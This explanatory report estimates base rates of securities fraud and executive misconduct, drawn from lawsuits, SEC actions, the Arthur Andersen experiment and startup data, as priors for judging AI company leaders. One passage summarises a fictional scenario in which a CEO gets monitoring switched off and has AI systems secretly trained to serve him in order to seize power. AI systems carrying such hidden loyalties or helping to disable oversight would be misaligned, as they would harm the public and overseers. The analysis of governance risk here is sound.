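# Base rates of executive fraud and abuse of power as a guide to the conduct of AI company leaders

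## What is being estimated, and about whom

The base rate of executive misconduct is the share of chief executives in a given group of firms who break the law or deceive their boards, investors or regulators over a given period. Financial economists and criminologists have tried for decades to measure it, mostly from lawsuits and enforcement actions. The base rate offers a starting point for judging AI company leaders, meaning the people with final executive authority over companies that train frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day). Outsiders can see little of how any one of these leaders behaves in private, but there is a long record of how other executives of large, fast-growing firms have behaved.

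Investors have reason to ask about fraud. Ivanova (2023), in *Sam Bankman-Fried and Elizabeth Holmes may just be the tip*, reported a study estimating that corporate fraud costs $830 billion a year. Rogelberg (2025), in *Forget the golden age of fraud*, reported a warning about the AI boom from Jim Chanos, an investor who had bet against the energy company Enron.

Researchers who study AI governance worry more about concentrated power than about shareholders' losses. *Extreme power concentration*, an article from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that advanced AI could concentrate power far more than today, when no company earns as much as 1% of world output. Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought has described several such futures for 80,000 Hours, including one in which the executives of a single AI company come to dominate the United States and eventually the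 world. Sam Altman of OpenAI also warned in a September post that people might lose control of the future to AI systems, or that one person or company might gather too much power, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* holds that no one company or oligopoly should control the economy or the basic architecture of society.

How much the leaders' own conduct matters depends on who can stop them. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on control and accountability in frontier AI, argues that the field has no single centre of control. Courts, boards and securities regulators have powers over the companies, but they mostly act after the event and on information the companies supply.

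The question comes up most directly in *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a fictional scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its members put the probability of such an outcome at between 2% and 20%, provided that AI systems do not themselves take over. The scenario assumes that developers can give AI systems the goals they intend, that nobody can reliably check what those goals are, that one company has a commanding lead, and that the chief executive is a power-hungry person who takes the chance when it comes. It leaves readers to decide how dubious the last assumption is, and a base rate is one way to begin.

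### Base rates and Bayes' rule

A base rate is the frequency of an event in a reference class, the group of past cases in which it was counted. If 3 of 100 firms in a group had to correct their published accounts, the base rate is 3%. An observer assessing a similar firm can use 3% as a prior, which is the probability given to an event before weighing evidence about the particular person or firm. An observer who thinks the new firm is riskier than the group may start with a higher prior. Choosing the group is also difficult, because every firm belongs to many groups.

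Evidence then moves the prior, and the likelihood ratio determines how far. It is the number of times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if the claim is false. Bayes' rule puts the parts together:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that something is so divided by the probability that it is not, and "posterior" means after the evidence.

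Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 houses in a town have a leak in the buried water pipe. An unusually high bill goes to 80% of the houses with a leak and 10% of those without one, because some people have guests or fill a pool. The likelihood ratio of a high bill is therefore 8, which turns prior odds of 1 to 99 into posterior odds of 8 to 99, a probability of about 7.5%. This matches the count of houses, since 8 of the 107 with high bills have a leak. On a street of old pipes where one house in five leaks, the prior odds are 1 to 4, and the same bill raises them to 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. An owner who considers only the bill, and not how common leaks are nearby, will misjudge the probability in at least one of these places.

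A trait that is equally common among honest and dishonest executives, such as confidence on stage, has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not change anyone's estimate of whether an executive is honest. Five news articles based on the same complaint should count as one piece of evidence.

### The AI company leaders

Sam Altman was chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, when he spoke at a conference at the start of December 2026 (Business Standard, *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'*, 2026). Dario Amodei is co-founder and chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and whose shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 (ABC News, *Who is Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic?*, 2026).

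On a strict reading of "final executive authority", Google's AI company leader is Sundar Pichai, chief executive of both Google and its parent, Alphabet. He used his authority in both roles to reorganise the company's AI work in August 2026, as he and Demis Hassabis described in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu has headed Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, since then, according to Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026). Hassabis, his predecessor, became the laboratory's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and Kavukcuoglu became a senior vice president, according to Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026).

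Mark Zuckerberg, who co-founded Facebook, is chief executive of its parent company, Meta. Elon Musk leads xAI. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) calls him its chief executive, and according to a headline that ran beside Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he was still overseeing the company's expansion in September 2026.

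The main Chinese developers include DeepSeek, which Liang Wenfeng founded in 2023 and has led since. Also in 2023, Yang Zhilin co-founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and Eddie Wu became chief executive of Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. Most research on executive fraud uses American firms and American enforcement records, so it applies less directly to these three men than to the others.

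Without Kavukcuoglu, the group has eight people. That is too few to calculate a base rate from, because a single case would change the rate by 12.5 percentage points.

### Four kinds of conduct

"Misconduct" covers acts with different victims and very different records, and a rate for one kind says little by itself about another.

Misstating results to investors is the best documented kind of executive misconduct. Investors who lose money have a reason to sue, and regulators publish many of their enforcement actions, so researchers have cases to count. In 2005, for example, a federal jury convicted Bernard Ebbers, chief executive of the telecommunications company WorldCom, of securities fraud after the company had hidden billions of dollars of costs to report higher profits.

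A chief executive can also deceive the board or a regulator. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in an American court in 2017 after fitting diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test ran. A chief executive who told the directors that a safety review had taken place, when it had not, would be practising the same kind of deception inside the company. Deception of a board comes to light less often, because the board may prefer a quiet departure to a public dispute. AI companies offer more opportunity for it than most, since they use their newest systems internally first. Stix and colleagues point to a large gap in what outsiders know about that internal use.

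Other executives use company assets or power unlawfully for themselves. A New York jury convicted Dennis Kozlowski, chief executive of the conglomerate Tyco, of grand larceny in 2005, over bonuses that the board had not authorised. Such conduct must be unlawful to count, because executives can also grow very rich within the rules. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Sells Shares Following Recent Nasdaq IPO* describes a $280 million sale made to the underwriters at the offer price and disclosed in a regulatory filing. This is an ordinary founder's sale and should not be counted as misconduct.

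Seizing political power means taking control of a state, or gaining power that no state can check, outside lawful process. The clear example for AI companies is still fictional. In the AI Futures Project scenario, the chief executive uses a hunt for spies as a pretext to have monitoring systems switched off, has the company's AI systems secretly trained to serve him, and ends up as the real authority behind a powerless president. Lobbying, donating to campaigns and accepting a government post are ways of gaining influence, but they count as seizing power only if the person breaks the lawful process to do them.

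Forecasts are hard to classify. In March 2025 Amodei said, in a remark that Stix and colleagues quote, that AI would be writing 90% of the code within three to six months. He did not say whose code he meant. The forecast failed if he meant all code everywhere, but if he meant the code at companies like his own, whether it failed depends on how one counts. Even if it failed, he misrepresented something only if he did not believe the forecast or implied a basis for it that he knew he lacked. Honest enthusiasts often miss their forecasts too, so the likelihood ratio of a missed forecast, as evidence of dishonesty, is close to 1 unless something else shows what the speaker knew at the time.

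Similarly, the US Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects many forecasts by listed companies from investors' lawsuits if the company attaches meaningful warnings or the investors cannot show that the speaker knew the forecast was false. The protection does not cover statements made in an initial public offering, when a company first sells shares to the public.

### Misrepresentation, materiality and intent

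Securities fraud is a material false statement or omission, made with intent, to people who buy or hold a firm's securities. Each part of that definition excludes some conduct that the other parts would allow.

Misrepresentation covers both a false statement and a half-truth, where the speaker leaves out a fact and so makes the rest misleading. Materiality sets a threshold of importance. The US Supreme Court, in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), asked whether there was a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important in deciding how to vote, and courts now apply the same test to buying and selling. Intent, which lawyers call scienter, concerns the speaker's state of mind. Most American courts accept a high degree of recklessness in its place, but an honest mistake is not enough, however large the loss. (Investors who sue for damages must usually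 show as well that they relied on the statement and that it caused their loss.)

In a fraud case, intent is the hard part to prove because few executives write down that they mean to deceive. Lawyers infer it from emails, subordinates' testimony, or the timing of share sales. Executives at a fast-growing firm can nearly always offer an innocent explanation, such as that the accounting systems lagged behind the business, a sales manager lied to head office, or the chief executive believed his own projections. Since *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007), a private securities suit can go forward only if the inference of intent is at least as compelling as the innocent explanations.

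Most cases end before anyone tests that inference at trial. Judges dismiss a large share of securities suits, and nearly all the rest settle. Trials are slow and costly for both sides, and the insurance that companies buy for their directors and officers adds another reason to settle. These policies commonly exclude fraud once a final court judgment establishes it, so winning at trial can leave investors without the insurance money they hoped to collect. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, has for decades let many defendants settle without admitting or denying its claims. A settlement therefore shows that the parties preferred a known payment to a trial. It is stronger evidence of wrongdoing than an allegation alone, but much weaker than a court's finding.

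The usual sources of data also differ in how much they establish. A securities class action is a lawsuit on behalf of all investors who traded a security while the alleged misstatement stood, and it begins as an allegation. An SEC accounting enforcement release announces action over alleged accounting or auditing misconduct, and many announce settlements. A restatement is a company's correction of accounts it has already published, which shows that the numbers were wrong but not whether anybody lied.

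Researchers have to decide which of these to count. Dyck, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Venture Fraud*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, study young companies backed by venture capital. Counting formal legal actions helps exclude trivial frauds, which regulators and litigants seldom pursue. But private firms are weakly monitored, so many frauds never lead to legal action. *Venture Fraud* therefore uses an extended sample of 907 cases, which includes dismissed suits and allegations from news feeds. This sample includes real frauds that a narrower count would miss, but also people who did nothing wrong. Every estimate in this field misses some frauds and includes some false allegations, and these errors push it in opposite directions. Correcting for the missing cases requires a detection likelihood, the probability that a fraud comes to light.

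### Yearly rates, lifetime risk, firms and persons

Published figures for fraud often disagree because they measure different things. Suppose a new fraud begins at 1% of firms each year (the start rate) and frauds last three years on average. The share of firms with a fraud under way during a given year (the prevalence) is then about 3%, because each year's new frauds run alongside those of the two years before.

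Lifetime risk is the probability that a firm commits at least one fraud over the whole period of interest. If every firm runs the same 1% risk every year, the figure for ten years is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. In practice, some firms are run by people who would never commit fraud and others by people who commit it repeatedly. The more the risk is concentrated in this way, the further the ten-year figure falls below 9.6%. So 1%, 3% and nearly 10% can all describe the same firms, and a writer can choose among them to alarm or reassure readers. Prevalence is the relevant measure for whether an AI company is misleading its investors today, and lifetime risk for whether its leader ever will.

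The rate of fraud among firms also differs from the rate among chief executives. Volkswagen pleaded guilty as a company, and the plea did not settle what its chief executive had known. If chief executives took part in half of all frauds by firms, a firm with a 9.6% risk of fraud over ten years would have about a 4.8% risk of a fraud involving its chief executive. The risk for any one person would be lower if two people held the post in turn, but a founder who stayed for the whole decade would carry the full 4.8%. Cases like Kozlowski's theft, in which the company was the victim, need a separate count because a count of frauds committed by firms can miss them.

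## Counting fraud at large public companies, including what is never caught

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that about 10% of large American public companies are committing securities fraud in an average year. The $830 billion cost that Ivanova reported comes from this study. Only about a third of the 10% is fraud that came to light, so the figure depends heavily on how the study estimated the undetected rest.

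### Four ways of counting

The study covers US companies with more than $750 million in assets from 1998 to 2005, a period that includes one full business cycle. Among the AI companies, Alphabet and Meta are most like the companies studied. Dyck and colleagues counted a company as committing fraud in each year of its misstatement, so their rates measure prevalence. Which years those were usually became clear only afterwards.

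Securities class actions gave a rate of 3.4%, and SEC accounting enforcement releases gave 2.6%. Counting only the class actions in which an auditor had exposed the problem, by resigning or qualifying its opinion on the accounts, lowered the class-action rate to about 1%. Restatements gave 13.5%, even excluding corrections of clerical errors.

Auditors expose few frauds partly because many frauds have little to do with the accounts. For example, investors sued the auction house Sotheby's for failing to disclose that much of its revenue came from fixing prices with its rival Christie's, though Sotheby's had not violated any accounting rules. In an earlier collection of class actions, 35% similarly concerned a company's failure to disclose some other breach of the law.

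The SEC lacks the budget to pursue every case. It issued an average of 54 accounting enforcement releases a year from 2001 to 2014, while investors filed about 220 class actions a year. Among the large companies in the study, SEC cases and class actions differ less in prevalence than in number, because the misstatements behind the SEC's releases lasted longer. The 122 SEC cases covered 369 company-years, about three years each, while the 241 class actions covered 464, just under two years each.

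A company may restate its accounts only because it misread a complicated rule, and the correction may hardly matter to investors. The restatement rate rose from 7.2% in 1998–1999 to 18.3% in 2002–2003, which may partly reflect more complex accounting rules. Dyck and colleagues do not treat the restatement rate as a rate of severe misreporting.

Counting class actions risks including too many weak cases, because specialist law firms file suits almost automatically when a share price drops sharply. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) started with 2,171 suits from 1996 to 2004, of which 501 concerned large domestic companies. They narrowed these to 216 by dropping dismissed suits, settlements below $3 million, cases where the alleged wrongdoer was an outside party such as an underwriter, and 14 suits over bad outcomes that the company could not have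 foreseen. The 10% estimate likewise refers to conduct that could lead to a settlement of at least $3 million. It is still a rate of alleged fraud, because a company may pay $3 million to end a suit over an honest mistake.

### Lawsuits and enforcement since 2005

Investors still file class actions at much the same pace. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings 2025 Year in Review*, which draws on Stanford Law School's database, counts 207 new suits in 2025, down from 226 in 2024. Excluding merger suits, the 2025 total was 201, close to the annual average of 194 since 1997. These suits named 3.5% of the companies listed on US exchanges and 5.8% of those in the S&P 500. The consulting firm NERA's separate count of federal suits was 207 in 2025 and 232 in 2024, according to The D&O Diary's *NERA Securities Class Action Lawsuit Filings Declined in 2025* (2026).

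Cornerstone Research's 3.5% can't be compared directly with the 3.4% from 1998–2005, because it is the share of companies that faced a new suit during the year, including suits that judges will dismiss. Of the federal suits from 2015 to 2022, 39% have settled and 54% have been dismissed, so about 42% of the resolved suits settled. If 42% of the 2025 suits also settle, and the alleged misstatements lasted a little under two years, as in the older data, then about 2.8% of listed companies, and 4.7% of those in the S&P 500, would have such a fraud under way in a given year. The conversion is rough, because dismissal rates may differ for the largest companies and some settlements will fall below $3 million, but it suggests that the observed rate has not moved far from 3.4%.

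The content of the suits has changed more. In 2025 only 16% of federal suits alleged accounting violations, down from 24% a year earlier, while 56% alleged false forward-looking statements. Accounting Today's *Accounting-related class actions plunge to record low* (2026) reports 34 accounting cases, down from 57. A failed forecast is weak evidence of dishonesty, so the average suit today may be weaker evidence of it than the average suit in 2002.

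Since 1997, 46% of federal securities class actions have settled, 45% have been dismissed, and 22 (0.4%) have reached trial, according to Cornerstone Research. Cooley's *Securities Class Action Trends in 2025* (2026) reports that dismissals in NERA's count rose from 105 in 2024 to 139 in 2025. Either judges have become less receptive or the suits have become weaker. The median settlement still reached $17 million, the highest since 2016.

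Suits about AI are becoming more common. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings 2026 Midyear Assessment* (2026) counts 15 in the first half of 2026, nearly as many as in all of 2025. Seven of the 15 concerned AI development. Investors filed 121 suits of all kinds in those six months, and a listed company's risk of facing one is on course to be the highest since 2019. AI-related suits from 2021 and 2022 have been dismissed less often than other suits from those years, but there are only 14 of them, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

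Enforcement figures are harder to update. The SEC reported 583 enforcement actions in fiscal year 2024, down from 784 the year before, but most had nothing to do with a listed company's accounts. Even a series limited to accounting cases would have the same problem as all these counts, because a 40% fall in a year could mean that companies are committing less fraud or that fewer frauds are coming to light.

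### The Arthur Andersen experiment

The share of companies with a fraud that comes to light equals the share that commit fraud multiplied by the detection likelihood. Rearranging this gives

Pr(fraud) = Pr(fraud and caught) / Pr(caught given fraud)

The counts give the number of frauds caught, but the total is hard to estimate because nobody has a list of undetected frauds. Dyck and colleagues estimated it from the collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest audit firms, which audited about a fifth of large US public companies in 2001. After the scandal at its client Enron broke that autumn, Andersen's other clients also came under suspicion and had to find new auditors, who did not want to inherit a hidden fraud. Journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) were looking for the next Enron. Nobody had expected the collapse, so the clients could not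 have improved their behavior in advance.

Dyck and colleagues compared 353 companies that Andersen had audited in 2001 with 2,404 others. In both groups they counted only misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Writing the equation above once for each group and dividing one by the other gives

(share of other companies caught) / (share of Andersen clients caught) = [Pr(caught given fraud, others) × Pr(fraud, others)] / [Pr(caught given fraud, Andersen) × Pr(fraud, Andersen)]

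Two assumptions simplify the right-hand side. The first is that Andersen's clients were as likely as other companies to commit fraud before the collapse, so the two Pr(fraud) terms cancel. The second is that the extra scrutiny after the collapse exposed every fraud among Andersen's clients, so the probability of detection for those frauds is 1. The right-hand side is then the probability of detecting a fraud at other companies, which equals the observable ratio on the left.

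The totals and the ratio in the paper imply that 51 of the 353 former Andersen clients (14.4%) had to restate their accounts, compared with 117 of the 2,404 other companies (4.9%). Dividing 4.9 by 14.4 gives a detection likelihood of 0.34. If the assumptions hold, about two-thirds of this kind of misreporting at the other companies stayed hidden. The same calculation gives detection likelihoods of 0.29 for auditor-detected fraud, 0.47 for class actions and 0.52 for SEC releases.

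Dyck and colleagues put the most trust in the ratios for restatements and auditor-detected fraud. A new auditor is well placed to find bad accounts but has no special way to discover price-fixing, so many frauds like the one at Sotheby's probably stayed hidden even at Andersen's former clients. Dyck and colleagues estimated the two ratios together and got a detection likelihood of 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.45. Dividing by 0.33 raises the class-action figure from 3.4% to about 10%, with an interval of 7% to 14%, and the restatement figure from 13.5% to 41%.

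| Measure | Observed yearly rate | Detection likelihood from the same measure | Prevalence using that likelihood | Prevalence using 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor-detected fraud | 0.8% | 0.29 | 2.8% | 2.5% |
| SEC accounting enforcement releases | 2.6% | 0.52 | 5.1% | 8.0% |
| Securities class actions | 3.4% | 0.47 | 7.2% | 10.2% |
| Restatements, without clerical errors | 13.5% | 0.34 | 40.0% | 40.6% |

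The headline 10% thus combines a count of class actions with a detection likelihood from other kinds of misconduct. There is a good reason to do this, but a reader who prefers to pair each measure with its own detection likelihood would get 7%.

The $830 billion figure is calculated from the 10%. Earlier research estimated that a company loses 25% of its market value when a fraud comes to light and about 11% when it does not, or roughly 16% on average across all frauds. If a tenth of companies lose 16% of their value, the whole stock market loses 1.6%, which was $830 billion for the US market at the end of 2021. Any error in the 10% therefore changes the dollar figure by the same proportion.

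### Testing the assumptions

Dyck and colleagues found no sign that Andersen's clients were worse companies to begin with. They compared them with other companies in 1998–2000 on eight measures of detected or suspected misconduct. In those three years, for example, 7.0% of Andersen's clients had a fraud that led to a class action, compared with 8.5% of other companies.

Andersen had more clients in utilities and communications, and fewer in banking and computers. Leaving out one industry at a time changes most of the ratios only a little, but the ratio for auditor-detected fraud doubles from 0.29 to 0.59 without communications and transport, which includes WorldCom, an Andersen client. That ratio rests on just 21 cases, about seven of them at former Andersen clients, so a few companies can change it a lot. The restatement ratio is much better support for the 0.33, because it rests on 168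 cases and stays at 0.36 without communications and transport.

Dyck and colleagues also ran a placebo test, repeating the comparison for 2004–2006, when the special attention to Andersen's former clients should have faded. If those companies were not unusually prone to trouble, the ratio should be close to 1. It was 1.12 for restatements, 0.98 for SEC releases and 0.63 for class actions. With only 53 cases, the class action ratio is not statistically different from 1, but it is not very reassuring either. If former Andersen clients faced that many more suits in normal times, the detection likelihood for class actions would be about 0.75 (0.47 divided by 0.63), and the prevalence would be about 4.5%.

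The placebo test is also evidence against the possibility that the scrutiny only brought forward discoveries that would have happened anyway. If so, Andersen's former clients should have had clearly fewer frauds exposed after 2003 than other companies, and they did not.

Scrutiny surely missed some fraud at Andersen's clients, although the estimate assumes it exposed all of it. Roughly a quarter of the clients that changed audit firm kept the same audit partner, who had moved with them and had little wish to find fault with earlier work. Scrutiny also increased at other companies after Enron and WorldCom, which narrowed the difference between the groups. Both problems make the true likelihood of detection lower than the measured one, so Dyck and colleagues describe their 10% as a lower bound.

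The 10% estimate is a lower bound only if the extra scrutiny uncovered real misconduct. An auditor taking over from Andersen might have insisted on correcting accounts that a more relaxed auditor would have passed. Lawyers might have sued former Andersen clients more readily because a settlement looked easier to get. Such cases would make ordinary detection look worse than it was, even though they involved no hidden fraud. The 10% could therefore be too high or too low, and the confidence interval does not account for this kind of error.

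Dyck and colleagues repeated the comparison for 7,553 companies below the $750 million threshold. The ratio was 0.42 for restatements and 0.29 for class actions, so former Andersen clients again had far more exposures. The ratio for SEC releases was 0.64, but with 40 cases it was not statistically different from 1.

The age of the data is a harder problem. Most of these frauds began before the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened auditing rules and made chief executives certify their companies' accounts. All of them predate the SEC's current whistleblower reward programme, which Congress created in 2010. Dyck and colleagues do not claim to know whether Sarbanes–Oxley reduced fraud. No audit firm of Andersen's size has collapsed since, so nobody has been able to repeat the experiment under the newer rules.

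### What other methods give

Several researchers have estimated hidden fraud without using Andersen, and most of the results that Dyck and colleagues collect lie between 10% and 18%. Wang, Winton and Yu studied 3,297 companies that went public between 1995 and 2005. They modeled whether a company commits fraud and whether the fraud comes to light in separate equations, using factors that should affect one but not the other, and estimated that 10% to 15% of these companies committed fraud. Hahn and colleagues used a related model and estimated a rate of 15% for the kind of accounting misconduct that the SEC investigates. Beneish and colleagues scored published accounts for warning signs, such as customers' unpaid bills growing faster than sales, and classed 18% of companies as fraudulent each year from 1997 to 2005.

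A survey of 169 finance chiefs at public companies also produced a figure of 18%, their estimate of the share of companies that manage their earnings to misrepresent performance. Finance chiefs know how managers adjust earnings, but they were giving their impressions of companies in general. The estimate covers more than fraud, because such adjustments can stay within the accounting rules.

Zakolyukina's estimate is far higher. In her model, 73% of chief executives manipulate their accounts and only 6% of the manipulation is detected. The model assumes that a chief executive weighs the gains from misreporting against the penalty if it is discovered, and she estimates the amount of manipulation that best fits the restatements on record. Her estimate covers breaches of accounting rules, so the right comparison is the 41% for restatements, not the 10% for securities fraud, and the gap is still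 large. When only 6% of manipulation is detected, a modest change in the assumptions about how executives behave changes the estimated total a great deal.

The estimates cluster between 10% and 18%, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the studies define fraud differently and mostly cover the same few years around the dot-com boom. Even so, they make it hard to defend the raw 3.4% as a full count.

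### Who exposes frauds

The one-third likelihood of detection is an average across the many ways fraud comes to light. Dyck and colleagues read around 800 news articles on each of their 216 cases to find out who first prompted its exposure. In about 30% of cases the company itself revealed the problem, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. Employees exposed 17% of the remaining 152, short sellers about 14%, and journalists and industry regulators 13% each. Auditors exposed only about 10% and the SEC 7%. Journalists matter more in the biggest cases, and their share rises to 24% when cases are weighted by their fines and settlements.

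Money affects whether employees report fraud. A person who reports fraud against the US government can collect 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. These rewards are especially relevant in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of healthcare frauds, compared with 14% of frauds in other industries.

Without such a reward, an employee has a lot to lose. Of the employees who exposed fraud and gave their names, 82% alleged that they lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed as a result. Auditors also took a risk. Half of those who exposed a client lost the account in the same year, compared with about 15% of those whose client's fraud came out some other way. Auditors' share of exposures still rose from 6% to 24% after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, so the likelihood of fraud being detected may have changed too.

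If a company's shares do not trade publicly, short sellers cannot short them and investors cannot bring the usual class action after a fall in the share price. Exposing fraud at these companies therefore depends more on employees and journalists.

Because so many frauds go undetected, a clean record is only weak evidence of honesty. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a company committed a fraud several years ago, long enough for it to have surfaced if it was ever going to. The chance of finding no suit or enforcement action is about two-thirds if there was a fraud and close to 1 if there was not, so a clean record lowers the probability of fraud from 10% to about 7%. A clean record is even weaker evidence against a fraud that is still under way, because exposure usually ends a fraud.

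### From a yearly rate to a ten-year risk

It is tempting to treat 10% a year as a fresh risk every year and to compound it over a decade. The result, 1 − 0.9¹⁰, is 65%, which would mean that most large companies commit fraud within ten years. This is a mistake, because it counts the same fraud again in every year that it lasts. The 10% is a prevalence, while the calculation needs a start rate:

start rate ≈ prevalence / average duration

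The 241 frauds in the class-action data lasted 1.9 years on average. Dividing the 10.2% prevalence by 1.9 gives a start rate of about 5.3% a year, which compounds to a ten-year risk of 42%. For SEC cases, a prevalence of 8% and a duration of three years give a start rate of about 2.6% a year and a ten-year risk of 23%.

The durations are uncertain. Lawyers choose the dates in a class action and have a reason to stretch them, since a longer period brings in more investors. If the real misstatements were shorter, new frauds must begin more often. But frauds that nobody exposes may last longer. If they lasted four years on average, the start rate would be about 3.5% and the ten-year risk about 30%.

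Repeat offenders reduce the ten-year figure further. At the extreme, if the same tenth of companies cheated all the time, it would be 10%. If one accepts the Andersen correction, between 20% and 40% over ten years seems reasonable for a large public company, and 65% seems too high.

### From the company to its chief executive

Much of this fraud would involve the chief executive. The main evidence is *Fraudulent Financial Reporting: 1998–2007* (Beasley, Carcello and colleagues, 2010), a study for COSO, a joint body of five American accounting and finance associations. It examined 347 cases of alleged accounting fraud from the SEC's enforcement releases. The SEC named the chief executive in 72% of them, and the chief executive, the finance chief or both in 89%.

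Multiplying the 5.3% start rate by 0.72 gives 3.8% a year for frauds that allegedly involve the chief executive, which compounds to 32% over ten years under the same person. That is probably too high for the head of a very large company, because the typical company in the COSO study had less than $100 million in assets, and the chief executive of a company that size is much more involved in the accounting. The SEC also prefers cases with evidence against individuals, whereas a class action may concern something a distant division did. If chief executives took part in only half of the frauds, the ten-year figure would be 24%. With the start rate from SEC cases and the original 72%, it would be 17%.

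All of these figures concern allegations, many of them settled, but the consequences can still be severe. *The Consequences to Managers for Financial Misrepresentation* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) followed 2,206 people whom the SEC or the Department of Justice had identified as responsible in enforcement actions between 1978 and 2006. By the end of the proceedings, 93% had lost their jobs. Prosecutors charged 28% with crimes, and the prison sentences averaged 4.3 years. But these rates cover only people whose conduct came to light and drew a regulator's attention. If one fraud in three surfaces, fewer than one in ten of the executives who commit these frauds will face a criminal charge.

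## Counting fraud at venture-backed startups

While they were private, OpenAI and Anthropic both raised money from venture capitalists, who buy stakes in young companies and often sit on their boards. The 10% estimate covers only large listed companies, so it leaves out companies at this stage. The fullest count of fraud at private startups is *Venture Fraud*, by Alexander Dyck, Freda Fang, Camille Hebert and Ting Xu. Dyck also worked on the 10% estimate.

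The number of cases in *Venture Fraud* has changed with each version. The November 2025 draft had a core sample of 550 and an extended sample of 907. The National Bureau of Economic Research version, published in February 2026, has 614 startups, and the abstract of a later revision gives 654. That abstract contains no percentages, so the detailed rates still come from the February version.

### What counts as a case

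The researchers drew on five sources, which differ in how much they establish.

| Source | Startups | What a case establishes |
|---|---|---|
| SEC civil actions | 124 | A regulator's claim that ended in a settlement or judgment |
| US Justice Department criminal cases | 77 | An outcome in the prosecutors' favor |
| Securities class actions | 204 | A suit that no judge has dismissed; about half have settled |
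| Other lawsuits in the legal database Westlaw | 200, plus 85 dismissed | Anything from a judgment to an untested claim |
| News reports | 17 | An allegation or an investigation |

Some startups appear in several sources. Removing the duplicates leaves 512 "enforced" cases and 102 others. The "enforced" label includes settled and pending suits.

In each case, a founder or startup allegedly misrepresented something important, such as its finances, technology, customers or use of money. The researchers left out bribery, insider trading, antitrust and labor violations, and personal misconduct. They included only American startups founded since 2000, and only frauds that allegedly began before the company went public or, for class actions, within two years afterwards. The median startup had raised $47 million by the time the alleged fraud came to light.

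Frank, which helped students apply for financial aid, is one of the clearest cases. JPMorgan Chase agreed to buy it for $175 million and then sued its founder, Charlie Javice, in December 2022. The bank claimed she had reported about 4.25 million users when Frank had closer to 300,000. Prosecutors charged her in 2023, according to Fortune (2024). A jury convicted her in March 2025, and that September a judge sentenced her to more than seven years in prison.

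The Spartan Micro case established far less. Investors accused its chief executive of hiding the company's financial distress, but the judge sent the dispute to private arbitration without considering whether the accusation was true. The researchers count dismissed suits like this one because suing is expensive and many dismissals are procedural. These are good reasons not to treat a dismissal as an acquittal, but they do not show that the accused lied. The researchers report that judges typically dismissed these suits for insufficient evidence or procedural faults, but do not give the proportions.

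A few other cases fit the definition poorly. The paper's list of its largest SEC cases includes Telegram, which the SEC pursued for selling unregistered digital tokens, not for lying about them. It also includes Luckin Coffee, a Chinese company, although the sample is of American startups. The researchers checked their sample against 24 prominent cases from a law school's digest of startup litigation and found that it included 19. The sample probably misses a larger share of obscure cases.

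### The rate of detected fraud

Of the startups that had raised at least $10 million, 1.85% had a detected fraud at some point, compared with 1% of those that had raised at least $1 million. In the $10 million group, the prevalence of detected fraud averaged 0.48% and rose from 0.11% in 2003 to 0.67% in 2021.

The 1.85% for startups and the 10% for large public companies measure different things, so they can't show which group is more honest. The 1.85% covers a startup's whole life so far but only fraud that came to light, while the 10% is for a single year and includes hidden fraud. The companies also differ greatly in size.

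The startup rate of 0.48% is more closely comparable to the 3.4% of large public companies that had a detected fraud under way in an average year, based on class actions. For listed companies of all sizes, *Venture Fraud* cites an estimate of 0.96%, twice the startup rate, based on SEC and Justice Department cases. But these rates cover only detected fraud, and fraud at private companies is harder to expose.

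Investors in a private company can rarely sue as a group. Courts allow group suits against listed companies by presuming that all the investors relied on the market price, which a false statement distorts. A federal court refused to make that presumption for the blood-testing company Theranos, because its shares did not trade in an efficient market. Investors in private companies must therefore each prove that they relied on the false statement, a problem that the legal scholar Verity Winship examined in *Unicorn Shareholder Suits* (2024). Fewer than 3% of securities class actions involve private companies. Elizabeth Pollman's *Private Company Lies* (2020) argues that the growth of private markets has left a large part of American investment with little scrutiny for fraud, and that public authorities should do more of the enforcement.

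Employees may know about a fraud long before anyone else but often take a long time to report it. *A fish rots from the head down*, from the University of St. Gallen, describes how they may at first condone a founder's conduct for the sake of the company's mission, and turn against it only as failures and dismissed concerns accumulate. But Epstein (2026) points out in *Shining a Light on Founder Fraud and VC Litigation* that startup disputes reach court more often than Silicon Valley folklore suggests.

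Nobody has measured how likely fraud at private startups is to be detected. If 10% of them were committing fraud in an average year, the observed rate of 0.48% would mean that about one fraud in 20 is detected. That is far below the one in three estimated for public companies, but the available evidence does not rule it out.

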